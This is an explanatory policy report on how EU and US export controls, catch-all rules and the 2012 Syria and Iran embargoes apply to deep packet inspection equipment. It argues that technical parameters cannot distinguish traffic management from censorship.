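# End-use controls and item-based controls on general-purpose network technology

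## How export controls work: lists of items, uses, buyers and destinations

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. Governments use them mostly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from states and groups they distrust. Much of the controlled trade is in dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military or repressive ones. Network equipment is an example, and one kind of it is especially hard to control.

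Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet has a header, with the addresses of sender and recipient, and a body, with a piece of the message, web page or video. An ordinary router needs only the header. Deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment also reads enough of the body to work out the content, or at least the type of application, and may then count, slow down, copy or drop the packet. A mobile operator can use DPI to stop video from crowding out phone calls, and a government can use it to block a newspaper. Both surveillance and non-surveillance systems use DPI, as Bromley (2017) notes in *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

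### What a licence is and who grants it

An export licence is a government's permission for a sale abroad (the European Union calls it an "authorisation"). Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), an individual licence covers one exporter and one buyer and normally lasts up to two years. A global licence lets one exporter ship a type of item to several buyers or countries. Any exporter that meets the published conditions can use a general licence.

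The EU sets common export control rules, but its member states decide on individual sales. For example, a Swedish company applies to the Swedish authority, which must consider international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk of diversion, where the goods end up with someone else. If another member state has already refused an essentially identical sale, the Swedish authority must consult that state before deciding. It can still approve the sale, but it must notify the other member states and explain why.

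In the United States, the main office is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but shares decisions with other agencies. In the talk *"Catch All" Controls*, Nilsson (2000), a Commerce Department analyst, described how the department referred cases, most often to Defense, Energy and State. Reviewers considered whether the item suited the stated use, what it might add to a weapons programme, and the records of the applicant and the buyer.

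A licence requirement differs from a ban because the authority may approve the sale, often with conditions. The chance of approval depends on the review policy, so two rules that cover exactly the same sales can have very different effects. Under some US rules, officials start from a presumption of denial, and BIS rarely approves anything for people under a formal denial order.

### The exporter's steps

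Suppose a company makes a box that uses DPI to manage traffic on mobile networks. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* starts from plain questions about the transaction: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they do with it? (A fifth concerns what else the other party does, such as financing a weapons project.)

To answer the first question, the company classifies the box by looking for a matching entry on the Commerce Control List, where most entries describe items by technical features. The company can do this itself or ask BIS, but a wrong classification does not excuse a missing licence. If no entry fits, the box falls into a residual class called EAR99. Nilsson put unlisted items at over 95 percent of US exports.

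If an entry does fit, it gives the reasons for control, which the company looks up on a chart of countries. An X against the destination means the sale needs a licence, unless a published exception applies.

Only the first three of the EAR's ten general prohibitions depend on the list and the chart. The other seven cover matters such as forbidden buyers, forbidden uses and embargoed countries, and they apply to EAR99 items too unless a rule provides otherwise. So the company still has to check the buyer's name against the government's lists and consider what the buyer wants the box for.

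Export controls also cover more than shipments of physical goods from the country that imposes them. In EU law, sending software electronically to a destination outside the Union is an export, so a download can count. In the United States, a foreign-made product can fall under the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content or is the direct product of certain US technology, so a vendor outside the country may need permission from BIS.

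The lists come largely from international agreements. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that began work in 1996, agrees by consensus on control lists for conventional arms and dual-use items. Most countries with such controls copy its list. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the group's decisions bind members politically, so each state has to write the list into its own law. The EU combines the Wassenaar list with those of three other groups, which cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological technology.

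### Four triggers

Whether a US exporter needs a licence depends on the item's control status, the destination, the end use and the end user (BIS, 2024). Each could be a separate reason that the traffic box needs a licence. The examples here are invented.

| Trigger | What sets it off | How it might catch the traffic box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | The product has features on a control list | The list has an entry for devices that inspect traffic above a stated speed, and the box is faster |
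| End use | The product is for a forbidden purpose | No entry fits the box, but the buyer means to use it to track dissidents |
| End user | A particular party will receive it | The buyer is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of parties to whom exports of US-controlled items need a licence |
| Destination | It is going to a particular country | The box is bound for an embargoed country, whoever the buyer is |

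(The Wassenaar list does have an entry for internet surveillance systems, though a much narrower one than the entry in the table.)

Few rules use only one trigger. The US country chart combines item and destination. Another US rule, which BIS summarises in its overview of end-use controls, combines all four triggers. It covers military uses and military buyers. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it applies to a set list of items, and for Russia and Belarus, it applies to everything under the EAR.

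Each government chooses whether to look at the buyer or the use. Guidance on military equipment from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) describes a common practice in which states may focus on the end user when the export is a finished product, and on the end use when it is a component for somebody else's product. A DPI module can be a finished product or a component.

End use differs from the other three triggers because it is a prediction, while the item, the destination and the named buyer can all be checked on the day of shipment. EU authorities normally require an end-use statement for an individual licence, but its reliability depends on the person who signs it. The same Wassenaar guidance warns of forgery and fraud, and lists checks on the buyer before licensing and inspections of the goods afterwards. The difference matters a great deal for network equipment, because an inspector can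 confirm that a traffic-filtering device is still in the right building but will find it much harder to confirm which filtering rules it will be running next month.

### Where catch-all controls came from

A catch-all control is an end-use or end-user control that applies to items that are not on any control list. According to Nilsson, the United States introduced its first catch-all control, for nuclear uses, in the early 1980s because officials had realised that common goods that needed no licence could help someone build a weapon.

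As the Cold War ended, Washington took many items off its control lists, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Meanwhile, US officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. President George H. W. Bush responded in December 1990 by announcing the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. As the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* reported at the time, it called for licences for any goods bound for a publicly listed company, ministry or project engaged in activities of proliferation concern. Catch-all controls like these partly made up for the shorter lists. Nilsson described the principle as control based on the use or the user "instead of on the capabilities of the equipment or technology".

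Bromley traces the first push for common EU rules to revelations that European companies had supplied material for Iraqi weapons programmes. The first EU legislation followed in 1994. A 1998 Commission proposal, included in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)257*, had one clause on weapons of mass destruction and another on military uses in countries under a UN embargo. By 2009 there was a third clause, for parts of military equipment that had left the EU illegally.

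Human rights came in more slowly, and at first only at the licensing stage. The 2009 regulation told member states to consider the EU's criteria for arms exports, which include human rights, when they assessed a dual-use licence. In a 2015 survey that Bromley cites, six of the ten member states that replied said the human-rights criterion was among those they used most often to refuse licences for cyber-surveillance technology. But the criterion affected only exports that went through licensing, and exporters did not apply for licences to sell unlisted items. Member states could add items to national lists on human-rights grounds, but this was still control by item. In 2021, Article 5 of the new regulation first made repression a trigger in its own right for controls on unlisted cyber-surveillance items.

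### Who has to find out

Catch-all controls cover items that are on no list, so exporters need another way to find out that a control applies. EU law provides three, which differ in who has to determine that it applies.

A company needs a licence to export certain items once the licensing authority tells it that they are or may be intended for a forbidden use. In the United States this notice often takes the form of an "is informed" letter, sent privately to one exporter. Exporters had asked for something like it. Nilsson recalled their complaint that they did not know which buyers and uses worried the government. According to BIS, each letter specifies the items or activities covered, the review policy and how to apply for a licence, and anyone who ignores it faces the same penalties as for any other breach. If the goods are already on their way when BIS informs the exporter, the exporter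 may not proceed without a licence.

This standard puts the burden on the state, which usually has better intelligence about foreign buyers than the exporter does, and it gives the exporter a clear answer. But it works only if officials hear about a sale in time, and a letter to one company does not bind its competitors.

Under the European Union regulation, an exporter that is already aware of a forbidden use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. This duty may tempt companies to learn as little as possible about how their products will be used. US law tries to prevent this by defining knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. BIS tells companies not to "self-blind", for instance by instructing sales staff to discourage customers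 from discussing the real use. In 2004 BIS proposed redefining knowledge around what a "reasonable person" would know, but its 2024 guidance still used the older wording.

The third standard, grounds for suspecting, is the most demanding for exporters, who must judge incomplete evidence and bear the consequences if they judge it badly. EU law lets each member state decide whether to adopt it. For the weapons and arms-embargo clauses, the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records that Italy, Austria and Sweden have adopted it and that Germany, France and the Netherlands have not, so the same suspicion may create a licence requirement in Italy but not in Germany.

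US practice falls between an awareness standard and a suspicion standard. A company may take a customer's word unless it sees a "red flag", an abnormal circumstance that should make it suspicious. If it sees one, it must inquire. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags include a customer who declines routine installation and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination.

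Most of these signs point to a hidden buyer or a false story, so they are useful for detecting the smuggling of weapons parts but rather poor for DPI. A national telecom operator has ordinary reasons to buy traffic equipment, will probably want the installation and training, and can start blocking newspapers later without having lied about who it was. The vendor will probably find the best evidence in the features the customer requests and in the customer's past conduct.

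### Over-coverage and under-coverage

Export controls can err by catching harmless sales (over-coverage) or missing harmful ones (under-coverage), and lists do both. Bromley and Brockmann (2021), in *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-use Regulation*, mention chemicals for toothpaste and software for self-driving cars among the benign goods that dual-use controls capture. SIPRI points to products that fall outside a list's technical thresholds but can still serve the uses the rules aim to prevent. Redrawing a threshold often reduces one error but increases the other. According to SIPRI, states have so far preferred under-coverage for surveillance tools, leaving those with real civilian uses off the lists for fear of disrupting the legitimate cybersecurity trade.

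End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item, so in principle they can block a sale to a censor and allow a phone company to buy the same equipment. In practice, they are only as accurate as the information about that use. If an exporter believes a buyer's false statement, a sale that should have been blocked goes through. A nervous exporter may also drop every customer in a difficult country, which cuts off legitimate buyers even though no official has refused a licence. Embargoes and lists of restricted buyers require less guesswork about use, but an embargo also blocks sales to a university that wants a faster network, and a listed company may buy through a front company.

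Officials can more easily correct the errors of a rule that catches too much than those of a rule that catches too little. They can still approve a sale that the rule catches unnecessarily, though the exporter faces delay, paperwork and perhaps a lost order. A sale that the rule misses usually involves no application, so no official reviews it.

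## Why technical parameters cannot tell traffic management from censorship

A control list sorts products by features that somebody can check before shipment. It can separate censorship equipment from traffic-management equipment only if the two differ in such a feature. Following one connection through a deep packet inspection (DPI) device can help show whether they do.

### One connection through one device

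Suppose a mobile operator installs a DPI device between its network and the rest of the internet, so that all its subscribers' traffic passes through the device. A subscriber opens the website of a fictional newspaper, the *Daily Courier*.

1. Capture. The device receives the packets and groups them into connections, using the addresses and port numbers in their headers.
2. Reassembly. A message may span several packets, which can arrive out of order, so the device puts them back in sequence.
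3. Identification. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the device cannot read the article. But the phone's opening message usually contains the site's name in plain text, because one server may host many sites and has to know which one the phone wants. The device looks for this name. If it finds none, it compares addresses, packet sizes and timing with known patterns (a video stream looks quite different from a phone call). Then it labels the connection.
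4. Rule lookup. The device checks the label, the time and the subscriber's account against a table of rules that the operator has written.
5. Action. It forwards, delays, drops or records the packets, depending on the rule that matches.

The operator could load any of these rules, or all of them at once.

| Rule | Which connections it applies to | What the device does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video rule | Streaming video between 6 and 11 p.m. | Limits each stream to 2 megabits per second |
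| Blocking rule | The *Daily Courier*, at any time | Drops the packets |
| Logging rule | The *Daily Courier*, at any time | Forwards the packets and writes the subscriber's number and the time to a file |

The throughput, depth of inspection and type of chip are the same in every row. Under every rule, the device has to examine all connections to find the ones that match, and it inspects packets to the same depth to recognise a video service or a newspaper. If anything, slowing video takes more processing, because the device has to meter a stream for as long as it lasts, while a blocked connection ends at once. Linking traffic to a particular subscriber does not distinguish the logging rule either, because operators need the same link to enforce data allowances.

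The video rule and the blocking rule are even closer than they appear in the table. If the operator replaces "streaming video" with "the *Daily Courier*", removes the time limit and lowers the speed from 2 megabits per second to 1 kilobit per second, the newspaper's site will in practice never finish loading, even though the device is still only limiting speeds.

A few lines in a rule file can turn a network device into a censorship tool. The buyer usually writes that file and can rewrite it in minutes, even years after the device arrived. Nothing crosses a border when the buyer does this, so there is no export for an authority to license. A customs laboratory that tested the device would find only that it can be used for both traffic management and censorship.

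A government that wants to record what everyone in the country does online, keep the records for months and search them by name needs storage and database software that traffic management does not require. A list of one newspaper's readers is a small file and can be kept without either. The main control-list entry for internet surveillance is based on the extra requirements of large-scale recording.

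### What 5A001.j covers

After revelations about European surveillance sales to Middle Eastern governments, EU member states were among the main proponents of stricter rules, and several proposed new Wassenaar entries in 2012 and 2013 (Wagner and Horth, 2025, *Digital technologies, human rights and global trade?*). The entry for "IP network communications surveillance systems", numbered 5A001.j in the EU list, took effect in the EU on 31 December 2014.

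The wording below comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The United Kingdom kept the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) after Brexit, and the British version has the same conditions. The EU replaced its list again on 20 November 2026, but *Check your material master* (2026), a guide to the update by the trade-software company AEB, describes no additions on network surveillance.

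A system has to meet every condition in the left-hand column. The other columns apply them to the example device under each rule.

| Condition | Video rule | Blocking rule | Logging rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works on a "carrier class" network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyses traffic at the application layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extracts selected metadata and content | No | No | Metadata only |
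| Indexes the extracted data | No | No | Perhaps |
| Is specially designed to search by "hard selectors" | No | No | No |
| Is specially designed to map the relations of a person or group | No | No | No |

The entry sets no numerical threshold for "carrier class" and gives only the example of a national-grade backbone. A national mobile operator's core network probably qualifies. The application layer is the level of web pages, calls and messages, above the levels that handle addressing and delivery. Any DPI device works there, so these first two conditions exclude very little of the DPI equipment that large operators buy.

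The extraction criterion is the first to distinguish between the uses. Under the video and blocking rules, the device reads the site's name to label the connection and then discards it, though this could arguably count as extraction. The logging rule keeps only metadata, whereas the entry refers to metadata "and application content", with voice, video, messages and attachments as examples. If "and" requires both, a list of visitors alone does not meet the criterion.

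Indexing means organising stored data for quick retrieval, which the log file may or may not allow. Hard selectors are details tied to an individual, such as a name, an email address or a phone number. An officer could search the log for a phone number, but any text file allows that, and nobody designed the device for that purpose. The log shows who reads the *Daily Courier*, but it does not show relations between people.

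On this reading, 5A001.j covers none of the three uses. Logging comes closest, and it would be covered if the vendor sold the device as part of a system designed to look people up and chart their contacts. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) cite identifying people who visit domains with criminal or terrorist content as a lawful use of these systems. The logging rule identifies visitors to a newspaper's site in the same way. Officials evidently had such uses in mind, but a device that only records visits lacks the mapping function that the legal text requires.

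A blocking device falls outside the entry for a simpler reason: everything after the first two conditions concerns collecting information about people, and an operator can block a newspaper by dropping readers' packets without collecting any information about them. The entry has no clause on dropping, delaying or altering traffic. States can write such clauses, as they did in the neighbouring entry 5A001.f, which covers radio jammers that selectively deny mobile service. But the Council's guidelines place those jammers outside the EU's separate category of cyber-surveillance items because they collect no data, and the same reasoning would exclude a device that only blocks from that category.

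The entry also excludes systems specially designed for marketing, network quality of service (roughly, speed and reliability) or quality of experience (how well the service works for the user). A vendor that developed its product for congestion management therefore has a second reason to treat it as unlisted, and neither reason depends on what the buyer intends.

The EU definition of cyber-surveillance items depends largely on the words "specially designed". Under the Council's guidelines, these words refer to the main purpose for which a product was developed, so an item can meet the test and still have other uses. According to the guidelines, products for monitoring users' traffic generally fail the test, even though someone might use them for surveillance. The test therefore depends on the developer's intent, and the developer of a traffic-management product can truthfully say that it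 was intended for traffic management.

Some other telecommunications entries on the list set technical thresholds that an engineer can measure. One covers certain radio receivers that have more than 1,000 channels and can switch between them in under a millisecond. The internet surveillance entry sets no threshold for throughput, number of connections or chip performance. It defines the equipment by its functions and the purpose it was designed for.

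Adding a speed threshold to the controls would separate large networks from small ones, but it would not distinguish censorship from traffic management. The Council's guidelines point out that mass interception depends on particular software and on advanced or specialised chips that raise the number of packets a system can process each second. An ordinary office computer could not inspect a national backbone, but an operator managing congestion on that backbone needs the same processing power as a censor. A threshold of 100 gigabits per second, for example, would cover the equipment of a phone company in a populous democracy but not that of a censor in a small country. A censor in a large country could avoid the threshold by splitting its traffic among several slower devices.

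### A hundred identical devices

To compare the errors using invented numbers, suppose a vendor sells 100 of these devices, 10 to censoring agencies and 90 to operators that will only manage traffic. Because the devices are identical, a rule based on technical parameters must cover all of them or none. An end-use rule can treat buyers differently, but imperfectly. Suppose it detects 60 percent of the censoring agencies and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other buyers.

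| Rule | Sales to censors that need a licence | Sales to censors missed | Harmless sales that need a licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter that covers the device | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Parameter that does not cover it | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| End-use rule | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |

The end-use rule makes 8.5 errors, against 90 or 10 for the alternatives, but the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. If one missed sale to a censor does as much harm as *c* needless licence applications, the total harm, measured in needless applications, is 90 if the parameter covers the device, 10*c* if it does not, and 4.5 + 4*c* under the end-use rule. The end-use rule does the least harm when *c* is between 0.75 and about 21. Above that, listing the device does the least harm, even with the extra applications. Someone who cares a lot about censorship could easily think that one national filtering system is worse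 than 21 delayed orders, so the arithmetic alone does not rule out lists.

However, it assumes that licensing officers recognise every censor who applies. They would have 100 applications for identical devices, so they could not tell them apart by technical specifications and would have to look at the buyers and their plans. If the officers also recognise only 60 percent of the censors, they will approve four of the ten sales to censors. The end-use rule misses the same number, with about 90 fewer applications for the government to process. Listing the device helps only to the extent that officials know more than exporters do, as they often will.

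The result also depends on how common censors are. If only one buyer in 100 is a censor, the same end-use rule flags about eight harmless buyers for every censor it detects, and exporters may well stop taking the flags seriously.

Neither kind of control does much about buyers who start censoring after the sale. Suppose five of the 90 harmless operators come under new governments after delivery and start blocking newspapers. A careful officer would have approved all five, because there was nothing to detect on the day of sale.

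### Products with few other uses

The example is unfavourable to control lists because the device is so ordinary, while other surveillance products are more specialised. SIPRI distinguishes "single-use" technologies, made specifically for law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, from "truly dual-use" ones, which have legitimate civilian uses but can become surveillance tools or parts of them. SIPRI says every cyber-surveillance item on the EU list is single-use. It treats facial recognition as truly dual-use, and DPI as a possible component of surveillance systems.

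One nearly single-use product is the IMSI catcher, which intercepts mobile traffic and tracks phones by their subscriber identity numbers. Entry 5A001.f covers equipment that extracts calls, data or identifiers from the radio link. It exempts equipment designed for mobile network operators, which leaves few buyers other than police, militaries and intelligence agencies. Entry 5D001.e covers monitoring software for law enforcement that searches intercepted material by hard selectors, such as names, and then maps a target's contacts or tracks the target's movements. It exempts software for billing and mobile payments because phone companies and banks also look up their customers by name.

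The 100-device calculation gives a different result for products like these. If 95 of 100 buyers are security agencies, listing the product requires needless licence applications for only the other five, and officials can examine nearly every sale that might matter. The product itself also contains evidence of its function. A system that builds a searchable file on each person has a database, a search screen and a manual that explains them, so an exporter will struggle to describe it as congestion management.

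When equipment has a single use, the control list identifies the right sales to review, but an official must still judge the end user because that use can be legitimate. The Council of the European Union accepts that states may intercept communications lawfully, so an official reviewing an application for an IMSI catcher has to determine whether the police force that would use it answers to judges.

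The single-use category could probably grow somewhat. SIPRI mentions data-retention systems, which store surveillance data for security agencies to use later. States have discussed them at Wassenaar, and Germany and Spain have put them on their national lists. A control on these systems might cover the storage used for a large-scale version of the logging rule, but it would not cover the blocking rule, which stores nothing.

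States would find it difficult to list blocking equipment directly because almost every operator blocks something. Operators use the same drop action to stop malware and spam, cut off subscribers who have not paid, and enforce court orders against sites with child abuse images. An entry for carrier-class equipment that can block by site name would cover most of the DPI market. A narrower entry might cover consoles that send a single blocklist to every operator in a country. These are closer to a censor's tool, but some democracies also maintain national blocklists.

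States have written control entries too broadly before. Along with the internet surveillance entry, they adopted controls on tools for intrusion software, which secretly takes over a phone or computer. According to Wagner and Horth, security researchers criticized these controls as far too broad, especially the one on technology for developing such software, which they expected to restrict ordinary defensive work. The United States obtained a narrower version in December 2017. The internet surveillance entry, which is much narrower and does not cover blocking, seems to have provoked less opposition.

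### Listing the module, the key or the service

If the hardware is the same in every case, perhaps the list should cover whatever enables it to censor. Vendors often ship network equipment with features switched off and sell software modules or licence keys that switch them on. In principle, a government could control the module or the key without controlling the hardware.

Item-based controls already cover some surveillance software separately from the device it runs on. Entry 5D001.c covers software specially designed or modified to provide the functions of listed telecommunications equipment. A module that added indexing, searches by name and contact mapping to an ordinary DPI device should therefore need a licence, even if the device did not.

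Controlling keys also has precedents. The European Commission's list has entries for frequency changers, electrical devices that can drive uranium centrifuges. A manufacturer can sell one with its performance capped by software and lift the cap later, so the list separately covers software that releases the performance (3D225) and "codes or keys" that do the same (3E225). Locking can also determine whether the main encryption entry in *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* applies. The entry covers products whose encryption is usable or can be activated by any means other than a secure "cryptographic activation".

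These precedents work because the locked capability is the one that worries governments. A frequency changer either reaches the controlled performance or does not. A DPI key would have to restrict censorship without restricting traffic management, but the example device uses the same features for both. Its video rule needs identification by application and a speed limit, which are enough to make a newspaper unreadable, so a customer could censor with only the traffic-management licence. Requiring a separate key for indexing by named person is feasible, but a key that controlled the blocking of newspapers would have to control all blocking.

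Even where a boundary exists, someone has to keep buyers from getting around it. Wagner and Horth note that governments worried from the start about how to regulate something as easy to redistribute as software. A buyer might break the lock, hire a local programmer to write the missing module, or copy a module that the vendor sold legitimately to someone else.

Requiring export licences for updates is a more promising control, but the updates themselves would not show officials which customers to refuse. Applications change constantly, and a deep packet inspection (DPI) device with old signatures gradually stops recognising them, so customers depend on regular updates from the vendor. Since an electronic transfer can count as an export, a licence requirement would let officials review each customer repeatedly, after seeing how it had behaved. But the signature that identifies a messaging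 app is the same whether the customer wants to speed the app up or shut it down. Officials would have to base their decision on the customer, so the requirement would be an end-user control, though a better-timed one.

Configuration services are the furthest from anything on the EU control list, even though a vendor's engineer who helps a ministry write its blocking rules probably knows more about the end use than anyone else outside the ministry. The list covers goods, software and technology, but it treats know-how for operating equipment leniently. A general note exempts the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair goods that are not controlled. The telecommunications entry for technology (5E001.a) covers know-how for the "use" of listed equipment but excludes operation. Teaching a customer to write rules for an unlisted device is therefore hard to control under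 the list.

A government could add the service to its controls, but it would have to describe it. "Configuration of DPI equipment" would cover every installation a vendor carries out. Adding "to block news" would make the description accurate, but it would also name a purpose and so amount to an end-use control. The Council's guidelines already take this approach. Their warning signs for exporters include a transaction involving items that could help to set up, customise or configure a system known for misuse in repression. To apply that test, the exporter has to know how the customer uses the system.

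## Embargoes on monitoring equipment for Syria and Iran after 2011

Governments can restrict exports by destination even when officials cannot tell a censor's device from a phone company's by examining it. In 2012 the European Union began to require a licence to export a long list of surveillance equipment, including deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment, to Syria or Iran. The United States already restricted nearly all exports to both countries, but a distributor in Dubai evaded the US rules by falsifying a few lines on its order forms.

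### The reports behind the embargoes

Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture of Finland's Nokia and Germany's Siemens, sold Iran's state telephone company mobile network equipment and, in 2008, a monitoring centre. A modern mobile network normally includes a lawful-interception function, which lets the operator hand over a subscriber's communications when a court or ministry orders it. The police or an intelligence service receives them at a monitoring centre, which Bromley describes as equipment for collecting, storing and analysing communications data.

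In June 2009, during the protests over President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's disputed re-election, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the centre had helped Iran to inspect internet traffic on a national scale. The company denied this, saying that it had supplied only the means to intercept local phone calls, not to inspect or censor the web, and that it had sold its monitoring business that March. The European Parliament criticised the company by name in February 2010. A few months later, one of the company's executives told a parliamentary hearing that it should have understood the situation in Iran better beforehand.

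So the best-known case behind the embargoes may not have involved DPI. But Iran was certainly spying on communications and blocking them. The EU put Iran's communications minister, Reza Taghipour, on its sanctions list in March 2012. Its reasons, given in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 264/2012* (2012), were that interrogators had used political detainees' mail and communications against them, and that after the election and during street demonstrations, mobile lines and text messaging had stopped working and the internet had stopped or slowed down in places.

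Concern about exports of monitoring equipment widened after the Arab Spring uprisings began in the Middle East and North Africa in late 2010. According to Bromley, journalists and campaign groups then reported that companies in the EU, the United States and Israel had supplied surveillance technology to several governments in the region. One report, in November 2011, was about an Italian company, Area, that was installing a monitoring system in Syria with parts from the French firm Qosmos and others. On 1 December, EU governments agreed to ban exports of such technology to Syria.

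### A list, a country and a use

*Council Regulation (EU) No 36/2012* put that ban into law on 18 January 2012. For example, an Italian company that wants to sell a DPI device to a mobile operator in Aleppo needs permission in advance under Article 4 if the device is in Annex V, the regulation's list of monitoring equipment. This requirement applies whoever the buyer is, as it covers sales to any person or body in Syria and sales of equipment for use there. It includes indirect sales and goods made outside the EU.

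The Italian authority must refuse the sale if it has "reasonable grounds to determine" that the Syrian regime, or someone acting on its behalf, would use the equipment to monitor or intercept internet or telephone communications in Syria. Otherwise it may approve the sale, and it must then tell the other member states and the European Commission within four weeks.

Officials deciding on an ordinary dual-use licence weigh several considerations against each other. Under these embargoes, they must refuse the licence once they find that the regime would use the device for monitoring. They don't have to decide whether the monitoring would be repressive, since a wiretap on a kidnapper counts as much as one on a journalist. They could hardly make that judgement from Rome, and in 2012 few people would have wanted them to give the Syrian police the benefit of the doubt.

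Article 4 creates a difficulty for ordinary phone networks. According to Bromley, large network suppliers such as Nokia and Ericsson are legally required to build in lawful interception or provide an interface for it. An authority that read the article strictly would have to refuse the interception part of any new Syrian mobile network, and the network might be illegal to operate without it.

The Iranian version, worded nearly the same, followed on 23 March 2012, when Regulation 264/2012 added Articles 1b and 1c and a new Annex IV to Regulation 359/2011, the EU's human-rights sanctions on Iran. The main difference is whose monitoring triggers a refusal. The Iranian clause covers monitoring by the government's "public bodies, corporations and agencies" as well as by anyone acting for them. This plainly includes a state-owned telephone company, whereas for Syria an official would have to show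 that the company was acting for the regime.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2013/255/CFSP* (2013), a version of the political decision behind the Syria regulation, bans equipment and software "intended primarily" for monitoring by the regime. EU governments could have relied on this use-based rule alone, but then an exporter who believed its customer's account of a traffic-management project could have shipped without asking anyone. The regulation's list requires the exporter to apply for authorisation, so someone else judges the customer's account.

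The controls also cover services. Article 5 of the Syria regulation requires permission for technical assistance with the listed equipment and for installing, operating or updating listed software. The definition of technical assistance includes training and spoken advice. Brokering, finance and any monitoring or interception service for the Syrian state also need permission. Officials must apply the same test of use to all of these. These rules are much stricter than the ordinary dual-use list, which mostly does not control the know-how for operating unlisted equipment. An engineer who flies to Damascus to help write the rules for a DPI system needs a licence for the visit if the annex covers that system.

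### Whether the annex covers a filtering device

The annexes for Syria and Iran are identical. They list deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment first, followed by 13 other kinds of equipment, including equipment for intercepting mobile phones, infecting computers remotely, recognising speakers and breaking Wi-Fi encryption. They also cover software and technology for developing, producing or using the listed equipment. They set no thresholds for speed, capacity or any other characteristic.

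Some entries are very broad. "Pattern Recognition and Pattern Profiling equipment" could describe a spam filter or a camera that sorts fruit. The drafters therefore specified at the end that an item is covered only to the extent that it falls within the description "internet, telephone and satellite communications interception and monitoring systems". They defined monitoring as acquiring, extracting, decoding, recording, processing, analysing "and" archiving call content or network data.

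That limit again distinguishes logging from blocking. A device that logs a newspaper's readers probably meets the definition, but one that only blocks the newspaper keeps no data. If "and" means that a system must perform every function in the definition, the annex does not cover the blocking device, even though DPI equipment is the first item it lists.

The definition can arguably be read more loosely, because the annexes also include equipment for jamming networks and satellites. Such equipment archives nothing, so that entry would be almost empty if every item had to meet the full definition. A cautious exporter would therefore apply for a licence. But the duty to refuse a licence covers only monitoring and interception, although the Council had complained about blocked lines and a slowed internet in Iran. If officials were sure that a Syrian operator would use the device only to block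 newspapers, they could refuse the licence, but Article 4 would not oblige them to.

*The Syria (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, which replaced the EU rules in the UK after Brexit, use simpler wording and list any goods that "can perform" deep packet inspection. This clearly covers blocking devices and many ordinary firewalls.

The EU annexes also exempt public-domain software, software that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help, and items already on the EU's dual-use list. The two software exemptions keep browsers and messaging apps out of the embargo. The third exemption presumably avoids double licensing, since dual-use items already need a licence under a separate regulation, which requires officials to take sanctions into account.

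The EU later imposed similar measures on other countries. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024) cite sanctions on Belarus, Myanmar and Venezuela alongside those on Syria and Iran, and describe such measures as a response to "exceptionally grave circumstances". These regulations covered only five countries and did not affect sales to the many other governments that censor the internet.

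### The American measures

Broad US embargoes on Syria and Iran already covered deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment without an annex naming it. The Syria embargo, based on a 2003 law, required a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations except certain food and medicine. The Treasury Department had barred most trade with Iran since 1995.

US export rules had less reach over foreign companies, and a European vendor whose products contained nothing American might ignore them. Such a vendor might still hope to sell to the Pentagon, so Congress tried to influence foreign companies through federal contracts. The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of July 2010 bars US federal agencies from signing contracts with any company that exports "sensitive technology" to Iran. The law defines this technology by its use rather than by an equipment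 list. It covers whatever the president determines is to be used specifically to restrict the free flow of unbiased information in Iran, or to disrupt, monitor or otherwise restrict its people's speech. That includes censorship as well as surveillance, but the word "specifically" makes the definition hard to apply to a device that also manages network congestion.

President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13606 on 22 April 2012. It freezes the US assets of people and companies that operate technology for disrupting, monitoring or tracking networks where this could help the Iranian or Syrian government commit serious human-rights abuses, and it bars the individuals from entering the United States. The same sanctions apply to anyone who sells either country goods or services likely to be used in this way. The first targets were the head of Syria's General Intelligence Directorate and six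 Syrian and Iranian organisations, including the directorate itself, the Syrian mobile operator Syriatel and the Iranian internet provider Datak Telecom. No foreign vendors were among them.

| Measure | Products | Use that matters | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU regulations on Syria and Iran | Those in the annex | Monitoring or interception by or for the government | Licence needed; refusal compulsory if officials expect this use |
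| US embargo on Syria | Almost everything under US export rules | None | Licence needed |
| US procurement ban of 2010 (Iran) | Any | Restricting information or speech | No US federal contracts |
| Executive Order 13606 (Iran and Syria) | Any | Disruption, monitoring or tracking that could enable serious abuses | Frozen assets and an entry ban |

The measures in the last two rows work as penalties. A company unsure about a customer cannot apply for a licence under either, and must guess how the US government would later see the sale. This uncertainty may make vendors more careful than a licensing rule would, or it may just make them avoid the country.

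### Letting ordinary tools through

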